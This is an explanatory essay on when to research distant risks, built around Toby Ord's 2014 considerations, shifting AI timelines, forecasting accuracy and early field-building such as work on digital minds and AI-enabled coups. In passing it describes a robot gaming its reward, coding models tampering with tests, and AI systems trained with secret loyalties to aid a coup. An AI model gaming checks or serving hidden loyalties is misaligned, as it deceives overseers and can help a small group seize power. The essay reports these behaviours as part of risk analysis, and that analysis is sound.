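# Nearsightedness and Course-Setting: When to Do Research on Risks That Lie Ahead

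## The question of when to do work on a future risk

Someone who wants to reduce a risk that lies years ahead has to decide when to work on it as well as how. For example, a researcher might have a year to spend on space law. If advanced AI sets off a burst of technological growth, companies and states may begin to mine asteroids and build industry in space, and somebody will have to settle who may take what. She could spend this year comparing ways to divide those resources, such as banning ownership outright, requiring United Nations approval for claims, or making an agreement that takes effect only once the space economy reaches a set size. Or she could wait until space mining is close. She would then know which countries and firms can reach the asteroids, what the machinery costs and what governments are willing to sign, so a year's work would fit the real problem much better. But the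 first claimants may have acted by then, and if nobody started earlier, there may be no specialists to consult and no draft to debate.

The stakes in this example could be large. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that a country or company that seized resources in space first could turn a temporary technological lead into lasting dominance without fighting anyone. They point to Russia, which expanded its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and remains powerful today largely because of that land.

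Most writing on this kind of choice concerns existential risk, the risk of an event that would wipe out humanity or permanently destroy most of its potential. It relies on a distinction between object-level and meta-level work. Object-level work aims directly at a specific risk or question, as when the researcher drafts rules for asteroid mining. Meta-level work improves other work, for example by recruiting researchers, raising money, training people or persuading a field to change direction.

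An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI that can do research drives very rapid progress in AI and then in technology generally. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, reserves the term for years of AI progress happening in months or less. AI systems would do research that produces better AI systems, which would then do the next round of research. Only thousands of people do research on the most advanced AI today. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* estimates that automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more researchers, because a company can run many copies of a system at once.

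MacAskill and Moorhouse look further ahead, to technology as a whole, and expect a century's worth of progress in under ten years. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, but they estimate that the cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. While the AI share is tiny, its growth barely affects the total. Once it rivals the human share, the total starts to grow at roughly the AI rate. Human deliberation would not speed up to match. To illustrate this, they ask the reader to imagine all the technological change from 1925 to 2025 happening to people who are awake for an hour and forty minutes a day.

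Post-intelligence-explosion challenges are the problems that an intelligence explosion would raise other than AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend for them). They include how to divide resources in space, what legal protection to give digital minds if some AI systems turn out to have experiences that matter morally, and how to stop a small group from using AI to take over a state. Terms and lists vary. MacAskill and Moorhouse write of "grand challenges" and include takeover by misaligned AI, while *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (Dickens, 2025) lists problems ranging from AI welfare to permanent mass unemployment. Some people would not count every item as an existential risk, but that matters little for timing, because the reasons for working early or late depend much more on how far off a problem is and how well anyone understands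 it than on how bad it would be.

### Ord's answer in 2014

In a short essay of July 2014, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord asked which kinds of work on existential risk are most valuable early and which late. He observed that this work would go on for decades, and that the value of an hour's work depends heavily on when it is done.

Ord weighed five considerations. Nearsightedness is the reason to wait, because the further off a threat is, the less anyone knows about its form, its likelihood and what would help, so early work is more often misdirected. Course setting is a reason to start early, because a change in the direction of later work does more good the sooner it comes. Ord uses self-improvement to mean a lasting gain in the abilities of a person or organisation that needs little upkeep, such as a university degree. The earlier it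 happens, the longer its benefits last. Growth is work that increases the labour or money available later, and early recruits and funds have time to bring in more of both. Serial depth is the number of research stages that researchers must finish one after another. Extra workers cannot shorten the sequence, so a long one has to begin early.

From these Ord drew a rough timetable, suggesting that people concerned with existential risk put more of their effort into meta-level work over the next decade and turn more to object-level research in the decades after that. Part of his reasoning was that general-purpose resources such as money, political influence and committed supporters hold their value better than a study of one specific danger when our understanding of the risks changes, because they can be used on whatever the final problem turns out to be. He thought of this as a portfolio that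 shifts over time, so the best career advice might begin with movement building or course setting, then move to accumulating flexible resources, and end with specialist technical work. He guessed that timing could change the value of a piece of work by a factor of ten or more.

Course setting, self-improvement and growth are all forms of meta-level work, so they favour doing that work first. Serial depth, the need for research to pass through a long chain of stages, is instead a reason to start the object-level research itself. Ord held that direct work should come late, provided it starts early enough to get through the stages.

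Ord's second caveat covers much of what researchers do. Some early object-level research may be necessary to find out whether a risk is credible, or which part of it deserves attention. Some may give a subject the academic standing that later attracts mainstream researchers. And a movement that stays abstract for too long will struggle to raise money or keep its members. In each of these cases, Ord argued, the early research is justified by its effect on course setting, self-improvement or growth.

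This makes the line between object-level and meta-level work depend on what the work achieves as well as on its subject. If the researcher spends her year on a detailed formula for sharing out asteroid metals, and the value of that work depends on somebody one day adopting the formula, nearsightedness applies in full. If the same work makes lawyers and diplomats aware of the question and of which parts are hard, much of its value survives even if the formula turns out to be useless. The caveat is reasonable for projects that will actually help to build a field, but it is easy to abuse, since almost anyone who wants to do early research can claim that theirs will.

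### The horizon behind the answer

Ord's timetable assumed that most of the risk from AI was something like 25 to 35 years away. He took the figure from a single survey, which Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe in full in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they asked about 550 people in four groups when there would be an even chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median of the 170 responses was 2040. Among the 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI, the median was 2050.

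The survey was thin support for a plan spanning decades. Of the 170 responses, 115 came from people who had attended conferences that its own authors had organised or hosted. The same respondents gave 2022 as the median year for a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI. That was only eight years after Ord wrote, so on the evidence he cited, object-level research saved for the 2030s might come too late. The survey suggested an even longer wait, though, for the problems that follow human-level AI. The median respondent saw a 10 per cent chance that machines would greatly surpass humans in most professions within two years of matching them, and a 75 per cent chance within thirty. Someone thinking about asteroid claims in 2014 could reasonably have placed the problem in the middle of the century or later.

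In March 2026, Ord published a new estimate in *Broad Timelines* for what he calls transformative AI, meaning systems that could take over the world if they were misaligned and that are doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038. The survey used a different threshold, so the comparison is loose, but the central date has hardly moved in twelve years, so the expected wait has shrunk from 26 years to 12. That is too short for a decade of mostly meta-level work followed by decades of research.

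### Less time, and other workers

Ord's median comes with a very wide 80 per cent interval, from 3 years to 100, and he gives about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years. Others expect it sooner. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gives a 60 per cent or higher chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. Jack Clark co-founded the AI company Anthropic, so he has a close view of the evidence but also a stake in it.

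Several forecasters shortened their estimates again in November 2026, after a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, responded that the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 after all. Eight months earlier, his median date for AI that matches top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks had been 2030. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted the most important data. Mother Jones also reports that many of the premises remain hotly contested, and that even most people who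 fear extreme risks from AI expect them in a few years, not a few months.

Some arguments also cast doubt on the intelligence explosion itself. In a July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord said that transformative AI is likely a decade away and that AI self-improvement might not work. A month later, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he used a mathematical analysis to show that growth can rise without limit by a finite date only if the time for each cycle of self-improvement falls rapidly towards zero. This makes such extreme growth harder to reach than recent economic models imply, though growth could still be faster than exponential.

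None of this fixes a date, so researchers have to plan for a range of dates. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a November 2026 post from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, rejects plans that assume more time than 2027 allows and plans that fail if the crucial events come later. The longer a piece of work takes to have an effect, the more value it loses if those events come early. Ord thinks a book needs about five years from planning to real influence. By his calculation, a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first leaves the book with 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have had, though on Kokotajlo's dates it would keep very little.

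People disagree about which of these futures should weigh most. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which it presents as a rough note, that efforts to improve the future in ways other than preventing AI takeover probably achieve most if AI research is fully automated ten or more years from now. Such efforts help only if humanity avoids a takeover, which Forethought thinks is more likely with more time to prepare. In a reply to *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter argues that most people should still focus on the short scenarios, partly because work designed for them transfers better to longer ones than the reverse. In another reply, a commenter complains that research reports on problems other than alignment almost never discuss how to solve those problems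 if time is short.

The second change since 2014 is who would do the later work. Ord expected later researchers to have better information and tools, but they were still people, so their number depended on how many had been recruited and trained. Now AI systems may do much of the later research. According to GovAI, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems were completing 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. These are the company's own figures, and they describe work on AI, where an experiment can often show quickly whether an idea is good. There is no such test for a proposed treaty on asteroid mining. Still, if the trend extends to such questions, the researcher must ask whether her year of work would be better aimed if she waited, and also whether it would add anything to what a very large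 and cheap AI workforce could produce later. The이 second question is the starting point of the argument for deferral, which means leaving a problem to more capable AI.

The prospect of AI labour makes waiting more attractive, but the shorter horizon makes it more dangerous. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, Forethought expects a fast intelligence explosion, with little time to use human-level AI workers before far more capable systems exist. If automation comes later, it expects slower progress and a longer period in which people could have such workers study questions like how to divide space resources. Early automation may therefore leave researchers less time both to do the work themselves and to delegate it to AI.

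## Why later work is better informed

To show how early work goes to waste, Ord imagined someone who thinks AI is the largest existential risk and spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She may later learn that another risk mattered more, or that a different part of the AI problem was more dangerous. She may have picked the right part but the wrong approach, doing technical research when policy would have achieved more. Even if she got all this right, mainstream AI researchers might have done the same work anyway, or later tools might have made it easy. Ord thought nobody could blame her for lacking foresight, but that she had left herself needlessly exposed to bad luck.

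Researchers misdirect their work when they choose the wrong risk, part or approach. Duplication and better tools reduce the value of work even when researchers choose all three correctly.

### How the losses multiply

The relevance factor puts these losses into one number. It is the value of a unit of work done now as a fraction of its value if done when the problem is close and well understood. Take the researcher who might spend a year on rules for asteroid mining, with figures invented for illustration:

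- There is a 0.6 chance that dividing up space resources becomes a serious problem at all.
- If it does, there is a 0.5 chance that the trouble comes from mining claims, which she studies, and not from something else, such as control of orbits.
- If it comes from mining claims, there is a 0.6 chance that a treaty, her chosen approach, is the right kind of remedy.
- Half of what she achieves would have happened anyway, because other people would have done it or later tools would have made it quick, so 0.5 of the value remains.

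The relevance factor is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.09. She would have to work for about eleven years now to achieve as much as in one well-informed year later. This is in line with Ord's guess, for which he showed no calculation, that it is quite plausible that specific research loses more than nine tenths of its expected value by being done now. That estimate doesn't require much pessimism, since none of the four numbers is below a half.

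It is also a reason to be careful with such estimates. Listing more ways to fail makes the answer smaller. If duplication and better tools each had a factor of 0.5, the result would fall to 0.045. Each number also has to assume that the earlier steps went well, or the same doubt counts twice. And the multiplication treats badly aimed work as worthless. If her work kept a fifth of its value when the aim was off, perhaps because voting rules designed for mining claims also suit orbits, the factor would nearly double, to 0.17. Real estimates would need evidence about how well people have prepared for past problems. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who built the relevance factor into a formal model, planned to look for such evidence in old predictions about how to deal with coming challenges, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*.

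The same arithmetic shows how valuable money's flexibility is. If a donor saves until the problem is clear, the first three numbers in the example no longer apply. Only the 0.5 does, so the money keeps more than five times as much value as the treaty research. Political influence is nearly as flexible, though a friend in a space ministry is little help if the problem turns out to be engineered viruses. Skills vary more in their flexibility. Knowledge of treaty law is still useful if the problem changes from asteroids to orbits, but not if it changes to one that only engineers can solve.

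### Information that arrives by itself

Waiting helps only when the missing information will become available anyway. The researcher will learn the costs of space mining and the positions of governments just by reading the news. But someone has to do the research to find out whether sharing the proceeds equally would put off investors, or whether a treaty could hold once one country is far ahead of the rest. If everyone postpones that work until the mining ships are ready, they will know no more about these questions than people do today.

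Waiting may be enough if she can name an event that would settle the question, though this is only a rough test. Some questions need both time and research. For example, an experiment on a new kind of machine has to wait until the machine exists. The relevance factor does not separate these cases. Her 0.6 for choosing the right approach might be low because it depends on events that haven't happened yet, or because nobody has compared the approaches. In the second case, a few months spent comparing them now could help everyone who works on the problem later choose a better approach.

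Information that arrives by itself also has to arrive early enough to use. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine all the discoveries, inventions and political changes of 1925 to 2025 falling between 1925 and 1935. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and people walk on the moon in mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first test of an atomic bomb follows around 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis, in late 1928, lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that they would probably have taken a much riskier course if forced to decide within twenty-four hours.

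In real history, someone who waited for the discovery of fission before working on the control of nuclear weapons still had more than six years before the first test. In the compressed decade, the same person would have 200 days. Each hour of work would be as well informed as it was in the real 1940s, but there would be far fewer hours, and ministries and parliaments would move no faster.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the thought experiment to argue for preparing in advance, but it also shows how hard that would be. In 1925 nobody could have drafted sensible rules for the atomic bomb, and the same imagined decade would also bring digital computers, genetic engineering and social media. Setting up a reliable line of communication between rival governments would have been a better use of effort, because it could have helped in several of the crises without anyone having to foresee them.

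### How fast foresight fades

If nearsightedness is real, people should be worse at forecasting distant events than near ones. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for past forecasts made at least ten years ahead but learned little from them. Many were too vague to check, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple method to compare their forecasts with, so nobody could tell whether a correct forecast had been difficult to make.

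Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) have since run a better test, in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. They scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups gave the probability that each of about twenty countries or other actors would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for changes to national borders, including secessions. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. For comparison, the researchers also scored a formula that gave every case the same probability, set with hindsight to the true frequency of change.

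| Brier score (lower is better) | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear status: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear status: formula | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: formula | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Forecasting errors grow with distance, partly because more happens in 25 years than in five, which also makes the formula less accurate. The gap between the forecasters' errors and the formula's is therefore a better measure of foresight. On borders, the forecasters' error was a third smaller than the formula's at five years but only about an eighth smaller at 25. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error was still half the formula's at 25 years. So foresight fades much faster in some subjects than in others,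 and expertise slowed the loss on nuclear weapons but made no difference on borders.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this evidence. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could only answer in steps of ten percentage points. The nuclear result depends on just three countries that changed status: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and the period was fairly calm. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5 per cent on average, while the others put it at 13 per cent. The specialists scored better because no war occurred, and would have scored worse if one had. This matters for existential risk because a good record on ordinary events may be weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare disasters.

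AI is a harder subject because it changes so quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with proven forecasting records). In late 2025 it asked them what score the best AI model would reach on a set of very hard programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported in 2026 that the median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published the results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33 per cent. The miss is less dramatic than it looks, though, because the test had only 15 problems. As one reader pointed out, GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while four earlier models had together solved three.

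The panel's next forecast of this kind went out of date almost as quickly. In April and May 2026 the institute asked for forecasts of the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an AI model would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year. The best model at the time could do tasks of 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

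Most other forecasters also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had predicted much slower progress than occurred, experts somewhat slower, and the heads of AI companies slightly faster. Lifland and Kokotajlo also overestimated the pace. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), they calculated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, and they later revised that figure to around 75 per cent.

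These forecasters were predicting results on existing tests only a year or so ahead, and they were still far off. That supports Ord's point about nearsightedness. But the direction of the error weakens the case for waiting, because anyone who planned to start work when AI was close, and relied on the median expert to judge when that was, would probably have started late.

### Forecasting and useful research

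Forecasting scores are only a rough guide to how useful early research will be, and in some ways they make it look more promising than it is. Tetlock's forecasters received a list of countries and a question about a weapon that had existed for more than forty years. Someone who studies future risks has to come up with the questions and possible answers herself, and in 1925 a researcher would not have known to ask which countries would test an atomic bomb.

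She also has to know what an action would change, which is a different skill from predicting events. A specialist who correctly expects North Korea to test a bomb doesn't necessarily know what would stop it. In AI systems, the two skills can differ widely. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI won a major forecasting competition in September 2026. Yet according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems that the Forecasting Research Institute tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on questions about what would follow if some condition were met than on ordinary forecasting questions.

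Early research can still be useful when the forecast behind it is wrong. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies the future of AI, estimated when AI would match human abilities by comparing the computing power available for training it with several guesses at the amount required, some based on the human brain. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of her assumptions held up, including the central one that growing computing power would drive progress, but that her date in the 2050s now looks about twenty years too late. Someone who read her report and decided to study the safety of much larger versions of existing systems would have chosen well, though they would have started too late if they had relied on her date.

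Some plans don't need a date. An agreement can be written to take effect once the space economy reaches a set size, whether that happens in 2035 or 2060. Its drafters need only a realistic range of possibilities, which they may be able to estimate even far in advance. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* found that simple statistical models gave reasonably reliable ranges for economic variables 10 and 25 years ahead.

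### Alignment research before large language models

Much alignment research, for example, began before anyone knew that the leading AI systems would be large language models, which learn by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. Some researchers saw this difficulty at the time. According to the Future of Life Institute summary of Cotton-Barratt's project, superintelligent systems would probably not use the architectures of the day.

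Some early work on AI risk has mattered little so far. In the mid-2010s the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, studied idealised reasoners. It asked, for example, how a perfectly rational program should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to prove. Developers of language models have made little use of the answers. Other researchers designed penalties to stop an agent from damaging its surroundings while it pursued a goal that a programmer had written by hand. Training on text teaches language models a good deal about what people would regard as damage, so that problem now takes a different form.

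Other early work also proved useful for later systems. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of short video clips of an AI agent playing a game or controlling a simulated robot, and asked which behaviour was better. A second model learned to predict these choices, and the agent learned to behave in ways that this model rated highly. Five years later OpenAI used the same method, with written answers in place of video clips, to make its language model GPT-3 follow instructions, and other companies adopted it. Early descriptions of possible failures also remained useful. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016, used an imaginary cleaning robot to explain how a system might earn its reward without doing the job, for instance by shutting off its vision so that it sees no mess. Developers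 now meet the same problem when a coding model tampers with the tests meant to check its code.

The work that carried over assumed little about how the machine would be built. Learning from comparisons, for example, only requires that people can tell which of two results is better. But this evidence comes from one field, viewed in hindsight, and people remember successes more easily than abandoned projects. It may also be too early to judge the theoretical work, because its supporters intended it for systems more capable than today's.

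The 2017 method is also hard to count as a success for early work because somebody would probably have developed something similar before long. Companies wanted models that follow instructions, since customers would pay for them. The theory of idealised reasoners had no such market, and much of it might not exist without a few committed researchers. If this pattern holds more widely, the numbers in the relevance factor are not independent, because work well aimed at the next generation of AI is also the work that others are most likely to do anyway. Early researchers would then do best to look for questions that matter for many kinds of AI but that no company has a reason to fund.

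## Setting a field's direction and finding neglected questions early

A researcher who finds a question that nobody is asking does most of her good through other people's work. Suppose the researcher with a year to spend on space law notices that her colleagues are all drafting rules about who may own an asteroid, and that nobody has asked how a government could check what a mining robot is doing hundreds of millions of kilometres away. She may have no idea how to answer this question, but if she convinces her colleagues that no ownership rule will work without an answer, some of them will start looking for one, and the field's later work will be more useful. Her discovery is an example of course setting because it changes the direction of that work.

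### What a better direction is worth

The value of changing a field's direction is the improvement it brings multiplied by the labour still to come. Suppose 100 researchers will work on space governance for ten years, or 1,000 researcher-years, and a better direction would make their work 10 per cent more valuable. Changing direction at the start would gain the equivalent of 100 extra researcher-years. Each year of delay would reduce that gain by ten researcher-years, so changing after five years would gain only 50.

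In his Global Priorities Project essay, Ord called it quite plausible that labour spent now on pointing people in a better direction could be ten times as valuable as ordinary work. He didn't show how he reached the figure. In the example, one researcher-year of course setting would be worth ten ordinary ones if it made the field's 1,000 researcher-years 1 per cent more valuable. In a field of five people with only 50 researcher-years ahead, it would have to make everyone's work 20 per cent more valuable. So Ord's figure is much easier to believe for a field that is large or will become large.

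But if most of the growth is still to come, there is less reason to hurry. Suppose 20 people work on space governance for the first five years and 180 for the next five. The total is still 1,000 researcher-years, but 900 of them fall in the second half, so a change at year five gains 90 of the possible 100. The same would be true if AI systems did most of the later work. However, 20 people are easier to persuade than 180, especially if the 180 have already trained for the wrong speciality. Ord worried that people concerned with existential risk might be making a mistake of this kind by building up specialists in a single danger when they needed more general-purpose labour.

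These sums also assume that the field would never have changed direction without the researcher. If someone else would have noticed the problem three years later, she deserves credit only for those three years. In the steady field of 100 people, that is 30 researcher-years instead of 100. The value of course setting therefore depends on how soon someone else would have done it.

### What the first work on a question produces

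The first paper on a question rarely answers it, but it can state the problem. For example, in *Sharing the world with digital minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argue that many moral intuitions rest on facts about human nature that need not be true of digital minds, and that some of these minds could have superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence.

They also distinguish claims that come from numbers from claims that come from what each mind is like. If a company can make a million copies of a digital mind overnight, giving each copy a vote would let whoever owns the computers decide the election. If a single mind gets far more happiness than any human from the same resources, a rule that sends resources to whoever benefits most would leave humans with very little. A limit on copying would help only with the first problem.

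Early work also gives other people a reason to join the field. The research agenda *Digital Minds*, for example, quotes an earlier warning that the number of digital minds could soon grow exponentially and vastly exceed the number of humans.

The hundredth paper on a question usually has less to add. By then other researchers have taken the most obvious and important parts, and everyone knows the question exists. The first paper can also help by showing that a question is confused or hopeless, which saves others the trouble. As of early 2024, according to 80,000 Hours' *Understanding the moral status of digital minds*, perhaps only a few dozen people were working on the most important questions about digital minds. One more good researcher could make a visible difference to a group of that size. (80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice.)

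But a question may be neglected because other people looked at it and sensibly gave up. And since a first paper's value comes mostly from the later papers that build on it, it's worth little if nobody writes them. In the early 1980s, a few legal scholars wrote about rights for robots and computers, and their articles attracted little attention for many years.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group that Bostrom led at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024, tried to make sure that others did follow. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), its researchers usually looked for an overlooked topic, showed that progress was possible, attracted able people to it, and moved on once the field could survive without them. Anders Sandberg worked there for most of its existence and admits that his account is biased. Two of the examples people most often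 give of the value of early course setting come from the institute's work.

### From digital minds to AI welfare

One of these cases is AI welfare, the study of whether AI systems have interests that people should protect. 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research* credits Shulman and Bostrom with pioneering the idea that AI systems might be conscious or deserve moral consideration, and says Anthropic now has AI welfare on its agenda.

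Only a few people connect the two. In a 2023 report that Sandberg includes in FHI's work on digital minds, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and others used theories from neuroscience to assess whether existing AI systems were conscious. Long, Sebo and colleagues then argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future. Butlin and Kyle Fish were co-authors, and Fish had started at Anthropic by the time the report came out. According to Transformer's *Anthropic has hired an 'AI welfare' researcher*, Fish's job was to investigate "model welfare" and what companies should do about it. Anthropic announced a research programme on the subject in April 2025.

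This makes some influence likely, but it is hard to trace to Shulman and Bostrom. In *Exploring model welfare* (2025), Anthropic mentions the report by Long and his colleagues, singles out the philosopher David Chalmers among its authors, and says that Anthropic supported an early project behind the report. It doesn't mention Shulman and Bostrom. It also gives a reason that comes from neither paper, which is that AI models can now communicate, plan, solve problems and pursue goals.

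Somebody at an AI company would probably have raised the question of AI's moral standing by now anyway. Philosophers were asking about the moral standing of robots by the 1960s, and in 2022 a Google engineer made international headlines by claiming that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. Calling Shulman and Bostrom's work "pioneering" therefore gives them too much credit for the general idea, though they have a better claim to the particular problem of minds that can be copied in huge numbers. Because of FHI's work on digital minds, a few researchers had also already spent years on the subject when the companies became interested.

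The field has grown since. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts from digital minds research and related fields. Their median estimate was a 90 per cent chance that computer systems capable of subjective experience are possible in principle. Researchers have also begun to run experiments. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested how five leading models dealt with other AI agents in seven situations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was the most likely to support an agent that expressed distress. The researchers can't tell whether concern for the other agent caused this, but they warn that such concern could make it easier for misaligned agents to cooperate, which would matter even if today's models feel nothing.

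### The seminars behind *Superintelligence*

The other case comes from MacAskill, who told 80,000 Hours in an interview that he attended seminars in 2012 and 2013 on the book that became Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He found them frustrating and "pie-in-the-sky", and did not expect the work to have much impact. He now thinks he was wrong, and hopes that early research can do for other problems what the book did for AI risk.

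According to Sandberg, Bostrom began a book on existential risk in general in 2009, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. In January 2011, FHI circulated an early manuscript at a conference where Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the new AI company DeepMind, spoke. A study group discussed the drafts and wrote its own papers, and FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers. The resulting book on AI came out in 2014 and became a bestseller.

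The evidence of influence is much stronger here than for AI welfare, because powerful people responded to the book itself. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that Elon Musk and Bill Gates publicly praised it. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that it was the best thing he had seen on AI risk. Musk later gave what Ough describes as the first major funding for AI safety work.

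The question was not new. The statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, and Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, had been working on the dangers for more than a decade. The book gathered their arguments and presented them to a much larger audience. Without it, the rapid progress in machine learning after 2012 would probably have started a similar debate before long, and almost certainly by the end of 2022, when ChatGPT made AI front-page news. The book therefore brought the debate forward by at most about eight years, and probably by less. Even three or four years would be valuable, because AI safety grew quickly in that period from a handful of people to a recognised field.

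It's less clear that all of the influence was good. The year after the book appeared, Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI, partly because they feared what others might build. OpenAI soon became one of the companies racing to create the most powerful AI. It's hard to say how much the book contributed to this, but people who accept a warning may still act on it in ways its author didn't intend.

MacAskill's hope of repeating the success also rests on an example he chose because it succeeded. FHI's other early topics did less well. Its main focus in the first few years was the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs that improve memory. Sandberg writes that by 2010 the field's likely impact over the coming years looked minor compared with that of AI and other catastrophic risks. In 2007 the institute held a workshop on copying the structure of a human brain into software, which helped to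 create a research community that has grown steadily but remains small and specialised. The same able people chose all these topics, and they could not tell in advance which one would matter most.

### AI-enabled coups

*AI-enabled coups*, a report Forethought published in 2025, describes how a small group could use AI to seize power. People who try to take over a state have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who might refuse. If AI systems can do those jobs, the plotters need far fewer people. The report also describes secret loyalties, where someone trains an AI system to serve a particular person while it appears to serve everyone. A government that used such a system in its army might not discover the loyalty until the coup had begun.

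The evidence of influence so far comes mostly from Forethought. Forethought says on its *Donate* page that it advises staff at leading AI companies on some of the risks it has identified, and that a team member is developing policy proposals and technical ways to check AI systems for secret loyalties. It also says its research was one of the main influences on 80,000 Hours' new ranking of the world's problems, which puts extreme power concentration second.

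All of this appears in a fundraising appeal, and none of it identifies a company or government that has changed a policy because of the report. The ranking is also weaker evidence than it looks, because MacAskill co-founded both organisations. It shows that the idea has spread among people who already talk to one another. *Superintelligence* also spread this way at first, but after a year or two it is too early to know whether this report will spread as far.

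People would have started to worry about AI and power without Forethought. Sandberg mentions an influential 2018 FHI report on malicious uses of AI, and 80,000 Hours points out that companies and governments are already in conflict over who ultimately controls AI. The narrower question of how to test a system for a hidden loyalty might have waited longer, since no public scandal has yet drawn attention to it. If AI could take over the work of soldiers and officials within a few years, raising that question even one year early would give researchers a good deal more time to work on it. A short head start may therefore be worth having, but there is no evidence yet that it will lead to working tests.

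### When the new direction is wrong

Course setting can be nearsighted too. Someone who sets a field's direction has to predict the future problem, and she may be no better at it than someone who works on the problem directly. If she is wrong, she wastes her own work and that of everyone who follows her advice.

Suppose the new direction has a 60 per cent chance of making the work of the field's 100 researchers 10 per cent more valuable, and a 40 per cent chance of making it 10 per cent less valuable. If they change at the start, the expected gain is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100, or 20 researcher-years. Suppose that by year five they would know more and have a 90 per cent chance of choosing correctly. The expected gain from changing then is 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 50, or 40 researcher-years. On these invented numbers, waiting doubles the expected gain, even though half the labour has already been done.

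80,000 Hours gives the example of the biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, which predicted that overpopulation would soon cause global famine. Many Indian states later required people to be sterilised before they could get water, electricity, ration cards or medical care, and China introduced its one-child policy. The fears proved wildly exaggerated. Ehrlich's book was one influence among several, and China's planners relied heavily on forecasts by their own scientists, but the case shows how much harm a vivid, mistaken warning can do once governments act on it.

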